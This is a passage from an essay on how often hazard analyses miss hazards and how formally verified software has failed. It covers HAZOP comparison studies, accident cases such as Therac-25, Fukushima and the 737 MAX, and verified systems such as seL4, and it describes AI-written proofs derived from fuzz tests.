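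The most serious problem discovered late was one the team had already recorded during the design. A single failure in the controller's circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team's original note was ambiguous, and the engineers fixed only part of the problem.

All these percentages assume that the team had found every hazard by the end. Only years of operation could test that assumption, and the plant had just started when Taylor and colleagues wrote, so they called their work a "Half Term Report".

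### Comparing separate lists

Another test is to have two teams study the same system separately. Britain's Ministry of Defence could do this when two companies competed to supply the same equipment for a land vehicle. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the companies' hazard lists. Both worked from the same requirements, followed the same safety standard and spent similar time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours). Halfway through, not counting hazards from features that the ministry later dropped, one company had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. By the end, the lists had 40 and 41, with 35 in common.

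Some differences arose because the companies had designed different equipment, but others look like oversights. Only one company listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. The counts also depend on judgment, because an auditor had to decide which entries matched. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" are easy to pair, but one company's single entry for "human error" corresponded to three of the other's, including inadequate training.

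The two companies gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards that both had listed. In two cases, one company rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. At least some of these differences had good explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials. But engineers use severity ratings to help decide which hazards get attention, so a wrong rating can have the same effect as leaving the hazard out.

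The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports closer agreement. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. This is the consultancy's own account, without published data, and the consultancy has an interest in showing that expert teams do well. The teams also worked in good conditions, with experienced leaders, accurate drawings and up-to-date procedures. In more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs the consultancy has audited, it reports that the team had not properly studied start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says 70 to 80% of major accidents happen during such non-routine periods.

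In *Results Matter*, MacGregor took three real HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities and made new lists of causes of trouble for the same facilities, using a rival method that he promotes. In his method, the analyst follows the flow through the plant before the meeting and imagines each component failing in turn. The HAZOP teams had listed 822 causes, 49% as many as the 1,682 on his lists. Some teams had considered pumps and valves failing one at a time and assumed that this covered a power cut, which can stop many of them at once.

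A longer list could contain more trivia. Pasman and Rogers mention an automated HAZOP program whose scenarios were correct and useful only 10 to 30% of the time. MacGregor has some evidence that the extra causes on his list weren't trivial. At the largest facility, an oil-refining unit, the causes that only his method found led to 111 recommendations. But the HAZOP team there had found 95 causes that his list lacked, so his longer list was incomplete too.

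The European Commission has paid for larger comparisons. In the first, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams reached very different results, and Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, explain that the organisers could not analyse the reasons in enough detail. The Commission therefore helped to fund a second, in which seven teams visited the same ammonia storage plant together, received the same documents and analysed the plant using methods they chose themselves. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important ones.

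Lauridsen and colleagues themselves warn that this result would mislead anyone interested in preventing accidents, because the methods differ greatly in their ability to find hazards and preventive measures. The comparison also could not reveal an event that all seven teams had overlooked.

The teams disagreed much more about how often accidents would happen. For a break in the connection between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm, their estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to once in nearly 7 million years. They used different failure data and considered different causes. The teams that calculated frequencies still largely agreed on which scenarios were the most and least likely. But a team that ignored accidents rarer than once in a million years would have kept or dropped this one depending on whose estimate it used.

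### Working back from accidents

Some researchers start from an accident and check whether the plant's hazard analysis had predicted it. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that studies of completeness, including this kind, commonly find that teams had identified only half of the important scenarios. The figure is hard to check because their abstract does not name the studies.

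MacGregor summarises a 2009 paper by Kaszniak on 21 serious accidents in the United States, which together killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing failure was a hazard analysis that had not identified a credible cause. Caseley and colleagues report experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. Neither result confirms the figure of one half, but both show that teams miss hazards that lead to accidents.

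Accidents are a biased sample of hazards, however. Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely accident scenarios, and a team finds 90 of them. Engineers then add safeguards that make each of those 90 one-tenth as likely. The 90 known scenarios now produce as many accidents as 9 unprotected ones would, while the 10 missed scenarios produce as many as before. An investigator who looks only at accidents will find that the team had predicted about 9 out of 19, or 47%, even though it had found 90% of the scenarios.

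More generally, if the team finds a share c of equally likely scenarios, and safeguards reduce the frequency of each to a fraction r of what it was, then

share of accidents the team had predicted = cr / (cr + 1 − c)

The better the safeguards work, the smaller r is and the worse the team looks. A figure of one half is therefore compatible both with the 90% from the Danish plant and with teams that find half the scenarios and add safeguards that do nothing. To tell these two cases apart, an investigator would also have to study plants that had no accident.

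### Why the figures differ

| Evidence | Share found | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, HAZOP alone | 35% | Hazards that someone could find from the diagrams |
| Taylor and colleagues, all desk studies | About 90% | Those hazards and the ones found at start-up |
| Suokas, reported by Caseley and colleagues | 89% | Hazards known to the experimenters, of the kinds HAZOP is meant to find |
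| Suokas, reported by Caseley and colleagues | 71% | Hazards in accident reports |
| Process Improvement Institute | 95% | Major scenarios found by another expert team |
| MacGregor | 49% | The number of causes on a rival method's list |
| Park and colleagues | Often about 50% | Important scenarios, in some studies judged after an accident |

The researchers calculated each of these percentages against a set of hazards they could count, because nobody knows how many hazards exist. Using another team's list tends to overstate the share found, since two teams with similar training are likely to overlook the same hazards. Accident reports are a stricter test.

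The miss rate also depends on whether a study counts hazards or their causes. MacGregor counted causes, and a single hazard, such as a tank overflowing, may have six. A team that names three of them has missed half the causes but still identified the hazard. For someone choosing properties to verify, missing a hazard is usually worse than missing a cause, because a proof that the tank never overflows can also cover the three causes that nobody listed.

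Taylor and colleagues distinguish two meanings of completeness: the share of hazards found, and the share of total expected loss that those hazards account for. A team that lists 99 small leaks and misses one explosion scores 99% on the first measure, but it may have missed most of the expected loss. All the percentages in the table measure the share of hazards, so even the Process Improvement Institute's 5% of missed hazards could include the worst accident at the site.

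### Why a team misses a scenario

*On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) gives ten reasons why a team may miss an accident scenario. A better or better-supported team could address most of them.

A team may miss a hazard scenario because it lies outside the scope of the study. Teams that work only to satisfy the American regulations examine fires, explosions and toxic releases from listed chemicals, and may leave out other chemicals and falls from ladders. Managers can widen the scope. The team may also not know about a particular cause, or may not understand a complicated set of pipes and be reluctant to admit it. A specialist could help in either case.

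Sometimes a team thinks of a scenario and dismisses it. If a process has run safely for years, people tend to judge an accident not credible. If the temperature has often risen too high without harm, they may judge the rise insignificant, although a larger rise could start a runaway reaction. A team may also record only the worst version of an accident. For example, it might recommend a barrier to stop vehicles from rupturing a pipe, but the barrier would not protect the pipe from a smaller break caused by an object falling from a lift.

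Teams overlook other scenarios, partly because the work is long and repetitive and people get tired. After finding a serious hazard, a team may feel that it has finished with that part of the plant. It may also treat two pipes as identical when only one has a relief valve. In MacGregor's first case, the HAZOP team listed about as many causes as he did for the early parts of the facility, but only 2 to his 10 for the last part. He suggests that the team was tired or running out of time.

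Checklists can help engineers miss fewer hazards. Taylor and colleagues recorded 19 disturbances on a set of equipment when they used forms printed with common causes, while an earlier analysis of similar equipment had recorded 9. They had also learned from the earlier analysis, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Long checklists can also be impractical. Baybutt cites one of 46 pages and says that no team could apply it throughout a study without exhausting itself.

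Picking a better team is also harder than it seems. Caseley and colleagues report that the most experienced analyst in one of Suokas's experiments found the fewest hazards.

Two of Baybutt's reasons would lead any team to miss some hazards. No method can identify every possible accident, and some accidents involve a phenomenon or a type of failure that nobody has yet discovered, such as an unknown chemical reaction.

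The remaining reason is that the sequence of events may be too complex, which is partly due to the team's skill and partly due to the number of possible combinations. Taylor and colleagues mostly studied single failures and single mistakes. Their 200 or so hazard sources form 19,900 pairs, and a team that spent five minutes on each would need about 41 working weeks of 40 hours. There are more than 1.3 million sets of three, so teams have to choose which combinations to examine. Serious accidents at well-designed plants often require several failures at once, because engineers have already guarded against single failures. HAZOP also divides the plant into sections, which makes it harder to see an accident whose causes lie in different sections.

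Baybutt argues that an accident does not by itself prove that the team's hazard analysis was poor. He wrote with lawsuits in mind, where a lawyer may argue that the team was negligent because its analysis left out what happened. The scenario may have been one that no reasonable team would have found. Or the team may have found it, and managers accepted the risk, had not yet finished the repairs, or installed a safeguard that failed. He compares blaming the team to blaming a doctor who gave responsible care to a patient who died.

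This is a fair defence of the people who made the list, although Baybutt works for Primatech, which sells hazard-analysis services and software. The defence doesn't extend to the list itself, because an omission makes the coverage claim false however careful the team was. An investigator who wants to know whether the team did its job has to read the records of the study, which may show that the team considered the scenario and rejected it, or that it never examined that stage of the plant's operation.

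## What went wrong in accidents where the hazard was not on the list?

After an accident, investigators can often establish why a hazard was missing from the engineers' list. The engineers may have agreed on a scope that excluded it, judged it not credible, or relied on an assumption that nobody had written down. It is also possible that nobody knew about the hazard, but this is rare. In most of the cases below, the hazard was left out even though someone other than the person who omitted it knew enough to list it.

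### Outside the agreed scope

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by AECL, a Canadian state company. Hospitals installed only 11, but six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

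The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it hit a target with a beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment, and a filter then weakened and evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable.

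In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. The analysis included computer hardware failures but explicitly excluded any remaining software errors, even though AECL relied on software to prevent the worst accident. AECL's reasons were that extensive testing had reduced these errors and that software does not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

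Software faults later caused overdoses. The Therac-20 had related faults, but its hardware interlocks were still there and prevented injuries. Leveson and Turner add that most computer-related accidents do not involve coding errors. A proof might have exposed the coding errors that caused these overdoses, but only if someone had first put the software in scope and chosen a property such as "the strong beam never fires unless the target is in place".

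AECL's confidence in the machine also affected how it responded to the accidents. After the first overdose, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. The physicist later estimated the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal dose is about 200. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch. It claimed its new design was at least 100,000 times safer, but admitted it could not be sure of the cause. A consultant, the Canadian regulator and a hospital's lawyer each asked for an independent check of the turntable's position. AECL did not fit one at the time, and three more overdoses followed the last of these requests.

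AECL eventually did a new analysis that included software. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* criticises it for assigning every kind of software fault the same rate, 1 in 10,000 per hour. The analysis still led to ten hardware changes. Inspectors could not gain much confidence in the code that spread the beam and selected its energy, so AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer.

Regulators can set the scope for a whole industry. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on chemical process safety that applied to flammable chemicals and to a list of other dangerous ones. To choose the reactive chemicals for its list, OSHA used instability ratings that the National Fire Protection Association had designed for emergency crews. The association had rated only 325 substances, and its ratings described how unstable each one was by itself or with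 water. They did not cover chemicals that are stable separately but react violently when mixed with each other. The Environmental Protection Agency made a separate list based on toxicity and flammability, without considering reactivity.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined 167 serious American accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between 1980 and mid-2001. Forty-eight of them killed 108 people in total. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's process safety rules covered. OSHA had chosen reactive chemicals for its list using the National Fire Protection Association's two highest instability ratings, but only 10% of the accidents involved chemicals with those ratings. About 60% involved chemicals that the association had either not rated or rated as no special hazard. Over a third happened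 when incompatible chemicals mixed, a hazard that no list of single substances can properly cover.

In 1999, hydroxylamine exploded at the Concept Sciences plant in Pennsylvania and killed five people. The Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Data* (2003) notes that one of the dead was a member of the public and that the EPA's rule did not cover the chemical.

After a 1995 explosion at Napp Technologies, the agencies' own joint investigation recommended that they consider adding more reactive chemicals to their lists, but by 2002 neither had done so. The Chemical Safety Board then asked OSHA to cover combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process. According to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*, the head of OSHA indicated that he would not amend the rule and would rely instead on guidance and employers' general legal duty to keep workplaces safe.

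### Considered and judged not credible

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of conditions it must withstand. TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, gives the plant's design-basis tsunami as 5.4 to 6.1 metres. TEPCO used a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002, and assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima. In July 2002, a government earthquake research body concluded that one could occur anywhere along a stretch of the Japan Trench that includes the area off Fukushima.

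Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, reports from court records that in 2006 the government told operators to recheck their plants, including against tsunamis that were very unlikely but reasonable to expect. TEPCO's civil engineers decided to use the government body's assessment, and in spring 2008 a contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The plant stood on ground 10 metres high. The engineers began to study plans for a breakwater and a seawall.

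On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second-ranking manager in the nuclear division, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and kept the old design height until the society answered. One of the engineers testified that he "lost heart". Another manager, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors he had thought it unrealistic to build for 15.7 metres. He also admitted there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

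The delay made other precautions harder to arrange. In 2009 the civil engineers proposed forming a team from several departments to consider what a tsunami would do to the whole plant. A manager elsewhere in the company objected that they could not ask busy manufacturers to work on a tsunami of unknown height. The height was still unknown because of Muto's decision the year before. The company did not accept the proposal. The International Atomic Energy Agency later found that TEPCO had taken no interim measures, according to a news report reposted by the fishworkers' organisation ICSF.

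On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and its reactors lost cooling. In a report the following year, TEPCO wrote that its employees could not possibly have imagined such an earthquake and tsunami. The earthquake was stronger than the one its engineers had modelled, but they had calculated a wave well above the level of the site. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. TEPCO has continued to argue in court that its precautions were appropriate given the scientific knowledge at the time.

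### Resting on an unstated assumption

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The official accident report (transcription hosted by the University of Bielefeld, 1996) describes a braking system that worked as designed.

The aircraft braked partly with spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both would be dangerous in the air, so the aircraft used sensors to detect whether it was on the ground. The spoilers could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override either condition.

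Pilots had warned of sudden changes in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual and tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, with 1,275 metres left, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

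The braking logic was meant to satisfy the property

if the spoilers or reversers deploy, the aircraft is on the ground

and nothing in the accident violated it. The passengers also needed something close to the converse:

if the aircraft is on the ground, the spoilers and reversers can deploy at once

This follows from the sensor conditions only if both landing gears come down firmly at almost the same time or the wheels spin up quickly. Those assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary landing, but they failed in a fast, tilted landing on a wet runway. The investigators blamed the crew first, for continuing to land with too much speed and a tailwind well above the limit, and said the design had also limited what the crew could do. Both findings can be right, and if the crew had flown the approach as the manual advised, perhaps nobody would have noticed the missing property.

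Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply upwards, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, explains why Boeing rated this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to reduce the forces on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. The rating determined how strict the equipment requirements would be.

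Boeing then tested pilots in a simulator by moving the aircraft's tail surface as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault, because it wanted to test how pilots would respond whatever the cause. This left out the fault's other effects, although it looks like a sound way to cover causes that nobody has thought of, much as a proof of memory safety covers attacks that nobody has invented. Besides triggering MCAS, the faulty sensor shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to interpret all of this at once, shortly after take-off. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, but its test also relied on the unstated assumption that they would have no other warnings to deal with.

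On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, eventually switched off the automatic control of the tail surface and landed safely. The next day's crew countered more than 20 nose-down commands before losing control. The assumption about pilots' reactions therefore held only for some pilots some of the time, which is not enough for a hazard that can destroy an aircraft.

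Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about reaction times. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". According to Business Jet Traveler, federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, and no rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the test. CBS News says the result appeared in six internal Boeing reports over several years.

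### Unknown to anyone

None of these cases involved a hazard that was unknown to science. The reactive chemicals study gives the best indication of how rare unknown hazards are, because the Chemical Safety Board checked whether each hazard already appeared in publicly available literature. More than 90% did, so at most 16 of the 167 accidents could have involved a hazard unknown to everyone. Companies that had tested the chemicals may have known about some of these hazards too, since the firms the board surveyed did not usually share detailed test results.

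A team can overlook a hazard that is easy to understand once someone points it out. IChemE's *Key lessons from incidents* (2021) describes an explosion at a factory that made acetylene, a flammable gas. The team that did the factory's hazard analysis in 1996 did not notice that a water pipe drained into an enclosed shed. In 2005 acetylene flowed back through the pipe, filled the shed and exploded, killing three workers. The company had also missed a required update of the analysis in 2001, which would have given it a second chance to notice the hazard.

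In another of IChemE's cases, staff at an oil refinery knew a great deal about a type of corrosion that thins steel pipes, and in 2011 they replaced much of a 12-inch section because of it. They did not consider that an 8-inch pipe of the same steel, carrying the same fluid, might also be too thin, and it burst the following year.

### Who knew, and why the hazard stayed out

| Case | Kind of omission | Who had pointed to the hazard beforehand |
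|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Outside the scope | Designers of earlier machines, who had fitted interlocks against it |
| Reactive chemicals | Outside the scope | Published literature, for over 90% of the accidents |
| Fukushima | Judged not credible | TEPCO's own civil engineers |
| Warsaw | Unstated assumption | Nobody mentioned in the accident report |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Unstated assumption | A test pilot and other Boeing employees, for parts of it |

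In four of the five cases, then, someone had foreseen at least part of the hazard. TEPCO's engineers had an estimate of the wave's height. AECL's earlier designers knew that a beam could fire with the wrong equipment in place, but nobody had identified the particular software faults that would cause it. At Boeing, different people saw different parts of the hazard. CBS News reports that one employee questioned the use of a single sensor, and that an engineer who saw a pilot struggling in a simulator in 2016 asked about repeated activation.

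In 2016 Boeing's chief project engineer for the 737 Max approved a more powerful version of MCAS. *Like A Greek Tragedy, Congressional Report on 737 Max Disasters* reports that he did not know it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had taken a test pilot more than ten seconds to counter. Nobody seems to have considered these facts together.

Cost and schedule clearly influenced Boeing. In 2013 the company decided not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, because emphasising this might increase costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. AirInsight reports that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the decision. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also blames pressure to keep production moving. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the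 report, which openly criticises both Boeing and the FAA, but its account of the 2013 decision rests on Boeing's own documents.

The evidence about cost is weaker for the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner say companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware, but they do not establish which of these motives AECL had.

At TEPCO the main obstacle was who held authority. Reactor specialists had the important jobs, and civil engineers had less influence. Okuyama reports that the civil engineers apparently had only two chances to discuss the tsunami risk with Muto, and that their group manager encouraged his staff to take up smoking to meet senior colleagues in the smoking room. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department and opposed building for the higher wave, later called himself "almost an amateur" in the subject.

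The people who carry out a hazard study often don't decide its scope. *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* (Turner, 2019) breaks a typical hazard study into 25 steps, and in the first the customer defines the scope and objectives. The facilitator and the team can do the remaining steps well and still miss every hazard the customer left out of the scope.

### The objection from hindsight

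Accidents show which exclusions were wrong but not how many were right. Investigators who know what happened can search backwards for a warning, and in a large organisation they will usually find one. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX. Records on that scale probably also contain worries about many things that never happened.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a company rules out 200 independent hazards, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident in any year. Over 25 years each hazard has only about a 0.25% chance of causing an accident. But the chance that at least one of them does is

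1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(200 × 25) ≈ 39%

If that happens, investigators will find that the company had considered the hazard and dismissed it. They will not hear about the other 199.

The reactive chemicals study has a similar problem. More than half of the accidents involved chemicals outside the rules, but the great majority of chemicals were outside the rules. If the covered chemicals made up a small share of what industry handled and were still involved in nearly half of the accidents, the regulators had picked out some of the most dangerous ones. The board's figures can't confirm this because they don't include how much of each chemical companies used. They do show that the lists left out a serious part of the danger.

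Whether it was reasonable to exclude a hazard depends on what people knew at the time and what a safeguard would have cost. Suppose an accident in the example above would cause $1 billion of harm. Each hazard then carries an expected loss of about $2.5 million over the 25 years. These figures justify a $100,000 interlock that removes one hazard but not a $50 million wall that does the same, whether or not the accident would have happened without them.

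Judged this way, AECL's decision looks poor even without hindsight. The company had removed protection that its earlier machine had, gave no justification for its probabilities, and refused requests for a position check when it already knew of an overdose. Boeing's reliance on a quick pilot response is also hard to defend, because a pilot in its own test responded slowly. That result was a good reason to run more tests, with the sensor fault included, although it did not prove that most pilots would be slow.

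Fukushima is less clear-cut because a seawall would have been expensive and experts disagreed about the earthquake. Okuyama accepts that managers have to weigh cost and other departments' views, and that they may reasonably disagree with their engineers. But he argues that they must first understand the technical judgment they are rejecting, and that TEPCO's managers did not. Muto's request for further study could be defended as a way to resolve the experts' disagreement. Doing nothing in the meantime is harder to defend, since cheaper precautions did not have to wait for an agreed height.

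None of this shows how often teams wrongly exclude hazards. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know which hazards teams rejected as well as which ones caused accidents. Turner writes that teams record only the hazards they find credible, so the evidence usually disappears when the meeting ends.

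## How have formally verified programs failed?

Formal verification leaves a better record because engineers have to write down exactly what they proved. When a verified program fails, anyone can compare the failure with the theorem. Sometimes the theorem left out the property that failed or relied on a false assumption about the network or the processor. In other cases, the fault was in unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. The tools that check proofs can also be faulty.

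### Faults around the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The developers of IronFleet and Verdi set out to prove that clients get the same answers as if one server handled every request in turn. Chapar's developers set out to prove a weaker guarantee, that no client sees an effect without its cause.

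Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs over more than eight months. Eleven involved the shim, the layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications. The other three were in the verification tools, and two of those could have let incorrect programs pass.

Verdi's shim saved a snapshot of the data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one. A crash between the two steps lost the data. The proof covered the protocol that keeps the servers in agreement and assumed that the storage code worked.

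Chapar's algorithm assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can do both. In one test, a client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another name. The network then delivered the first message again, and the server put "NA" back. A third client could now see the reply but not the request it answered, which the theorem ruled out for a reliable network.

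IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once, although its code did so. A client that receives no reply may resend its request, and without this protection a customer who withdraws $100 could lose $200. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of the guarantee did not include this protection. They added a comment to the code to make that clear.

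Fonseca and colleagues also searched for errors in the protocols that the developers had verified, and found none. Such errors are common even in mature unverified systems. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and none of the shim bugs were in IronFleet. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same resources on other methods. Fonseca and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their results support the claim that proof removed protocol errors, but not that it took fewer resources than other methods would have.

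The compiler CompCert, which is proved to produce programs that behave as their source code allows, did well in a harsher test. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 new bugs in the compilers they tested. The few they found in CompCert included wrong output from an unverified part of the compiler. Another fault came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After the developers fixed these, the researchers found no further case in which CompCert produced wrong code, in about six years of processor time.

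A verified program can still fail because of bugs in the unverified code it depends on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in the proof language Lean. The test exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that every Lean program needs in order to run.

### Timing and the seL4 kernel

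The main proof for the seL4 kernel assumes that the processor behaves as its model describes and that some unproved code is correct, including the boot code and the code that manages the caches. In 2013 researchers added a proof of non-interference, the secrecy property discussed earlier, for suitably configured systems. This proof covers leaks through stored data but not through timing.

Programs on one processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker's program can fill the cache with its own data and wait while another program runs. When the other program uses certain addresses, it pushes some of the attacker's data out of the cache, and that data then takes longer to read. By timing the reads, the attacker learns which addresses the other program used, and these may depend on a secret key.

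David Cock and colleagues measured leaks of this kind on seL4 in 2014 and found that the known defences worked well on processors a few generations old but less well on newer ones. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess what a program will do next and start on it early. A processor that guesses wrong discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses.

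None of this contradicts seL4's theorems, and its developers had openly excluded timing. The environment model includes what is in memory but not how long a read takes, so nobody could use it to state the missing property.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms to each side who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, which attacked the same handshake and affected nearly every Wi-Fi device.

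The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends the fourth. An attacker who blocks the fourth message makes the access point resend the third. The phone then reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter that numbers its packets.

The counter matters because the phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If a number comes round again under the same key, two messages m₁ and m₂ share the same stream k. The attacker can record both encrypted packets, c₁ and c₂, and combine them bit by bit (⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match):

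c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The stream cancels out. If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard web request, the same calculation reveals m₂.

The attack doesn't reveal the key or let anyone impersonate either side, so the theorem that Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 still holds. The theorem doesn't rule out a device reusing a packet number under the same key, because their model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not what a device does when it installs one.

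### Old tests as new specifications

People did most of this older proof work by hand. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts seL4 at about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Now that AI models do much of this work, engineers can verify many programs at once, provided they have a property to prove about each.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a joint project with the verification company Theorem that took its properties from existing tests. Many open-source developers maintain fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem used 239 of these, covering 123 libraries. As Lim and colleagues explain, software compiles each test together with its library into one program, adding checks that turn illegal memory accesses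 into crashes. It then generates a theorem automatically:

for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion

Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and a computer checks it. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines.

This result is strong within its scope because, like any proof of memory safety, it rules out even attacks that nobody has imagined. But the developers who wrote the fuzz tests, often years earlier, had in effect set that scope. They wanted to test the library quickly with random data and had no reason to describe everything its users might do.

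Lim and colleagues construct an example of what this can leave out. A small library lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof shows that this never goes wrong. The theorem doesn't cover a second read, although the library allows one. The library limits each read to the total size of the stream when it should use the amount still unread. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end.

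Lim and colleagues also measured what share of each library's functions the fuzz tests mention, for 29 of the libraries with published proofs. The average was 22.1%, with 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. These figures do not measure risk, since a rarely used function counts as much as one that every program calls. The researchers, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, also have their own method to promote. They wrote broader tests that make legal calls in any order. These mention 89.3% of the functions on average, but the researchers have not yet proved that the libraries pass them. When they ran the broader tests as ordinary fuzz tests, they found new bugs, which is better evidence of a real gap than the constructed example.

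The project also states limits on the machine its proofs cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the model covers single-threaded programs running on a RISC-V processor under Linux with a fixed memory budget, and the result does not show that the libraries have no other bugs. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's admission that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip's team has proved a security property of a program for x86, the usual kind of processor in PCs, but their theorem assumes the exact processor of their test machine and allows the program to crash during start-up.

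When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version, so the proof does not apply to the old version, which some people may still run.

Proving the absence of crashes also leaves out most logic bugs, in which a program does the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and the theorem covers those checks too. But the theorem still holds if a library misreads a number in a bank record and no test checks the value.

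### Chosen properties for Signal

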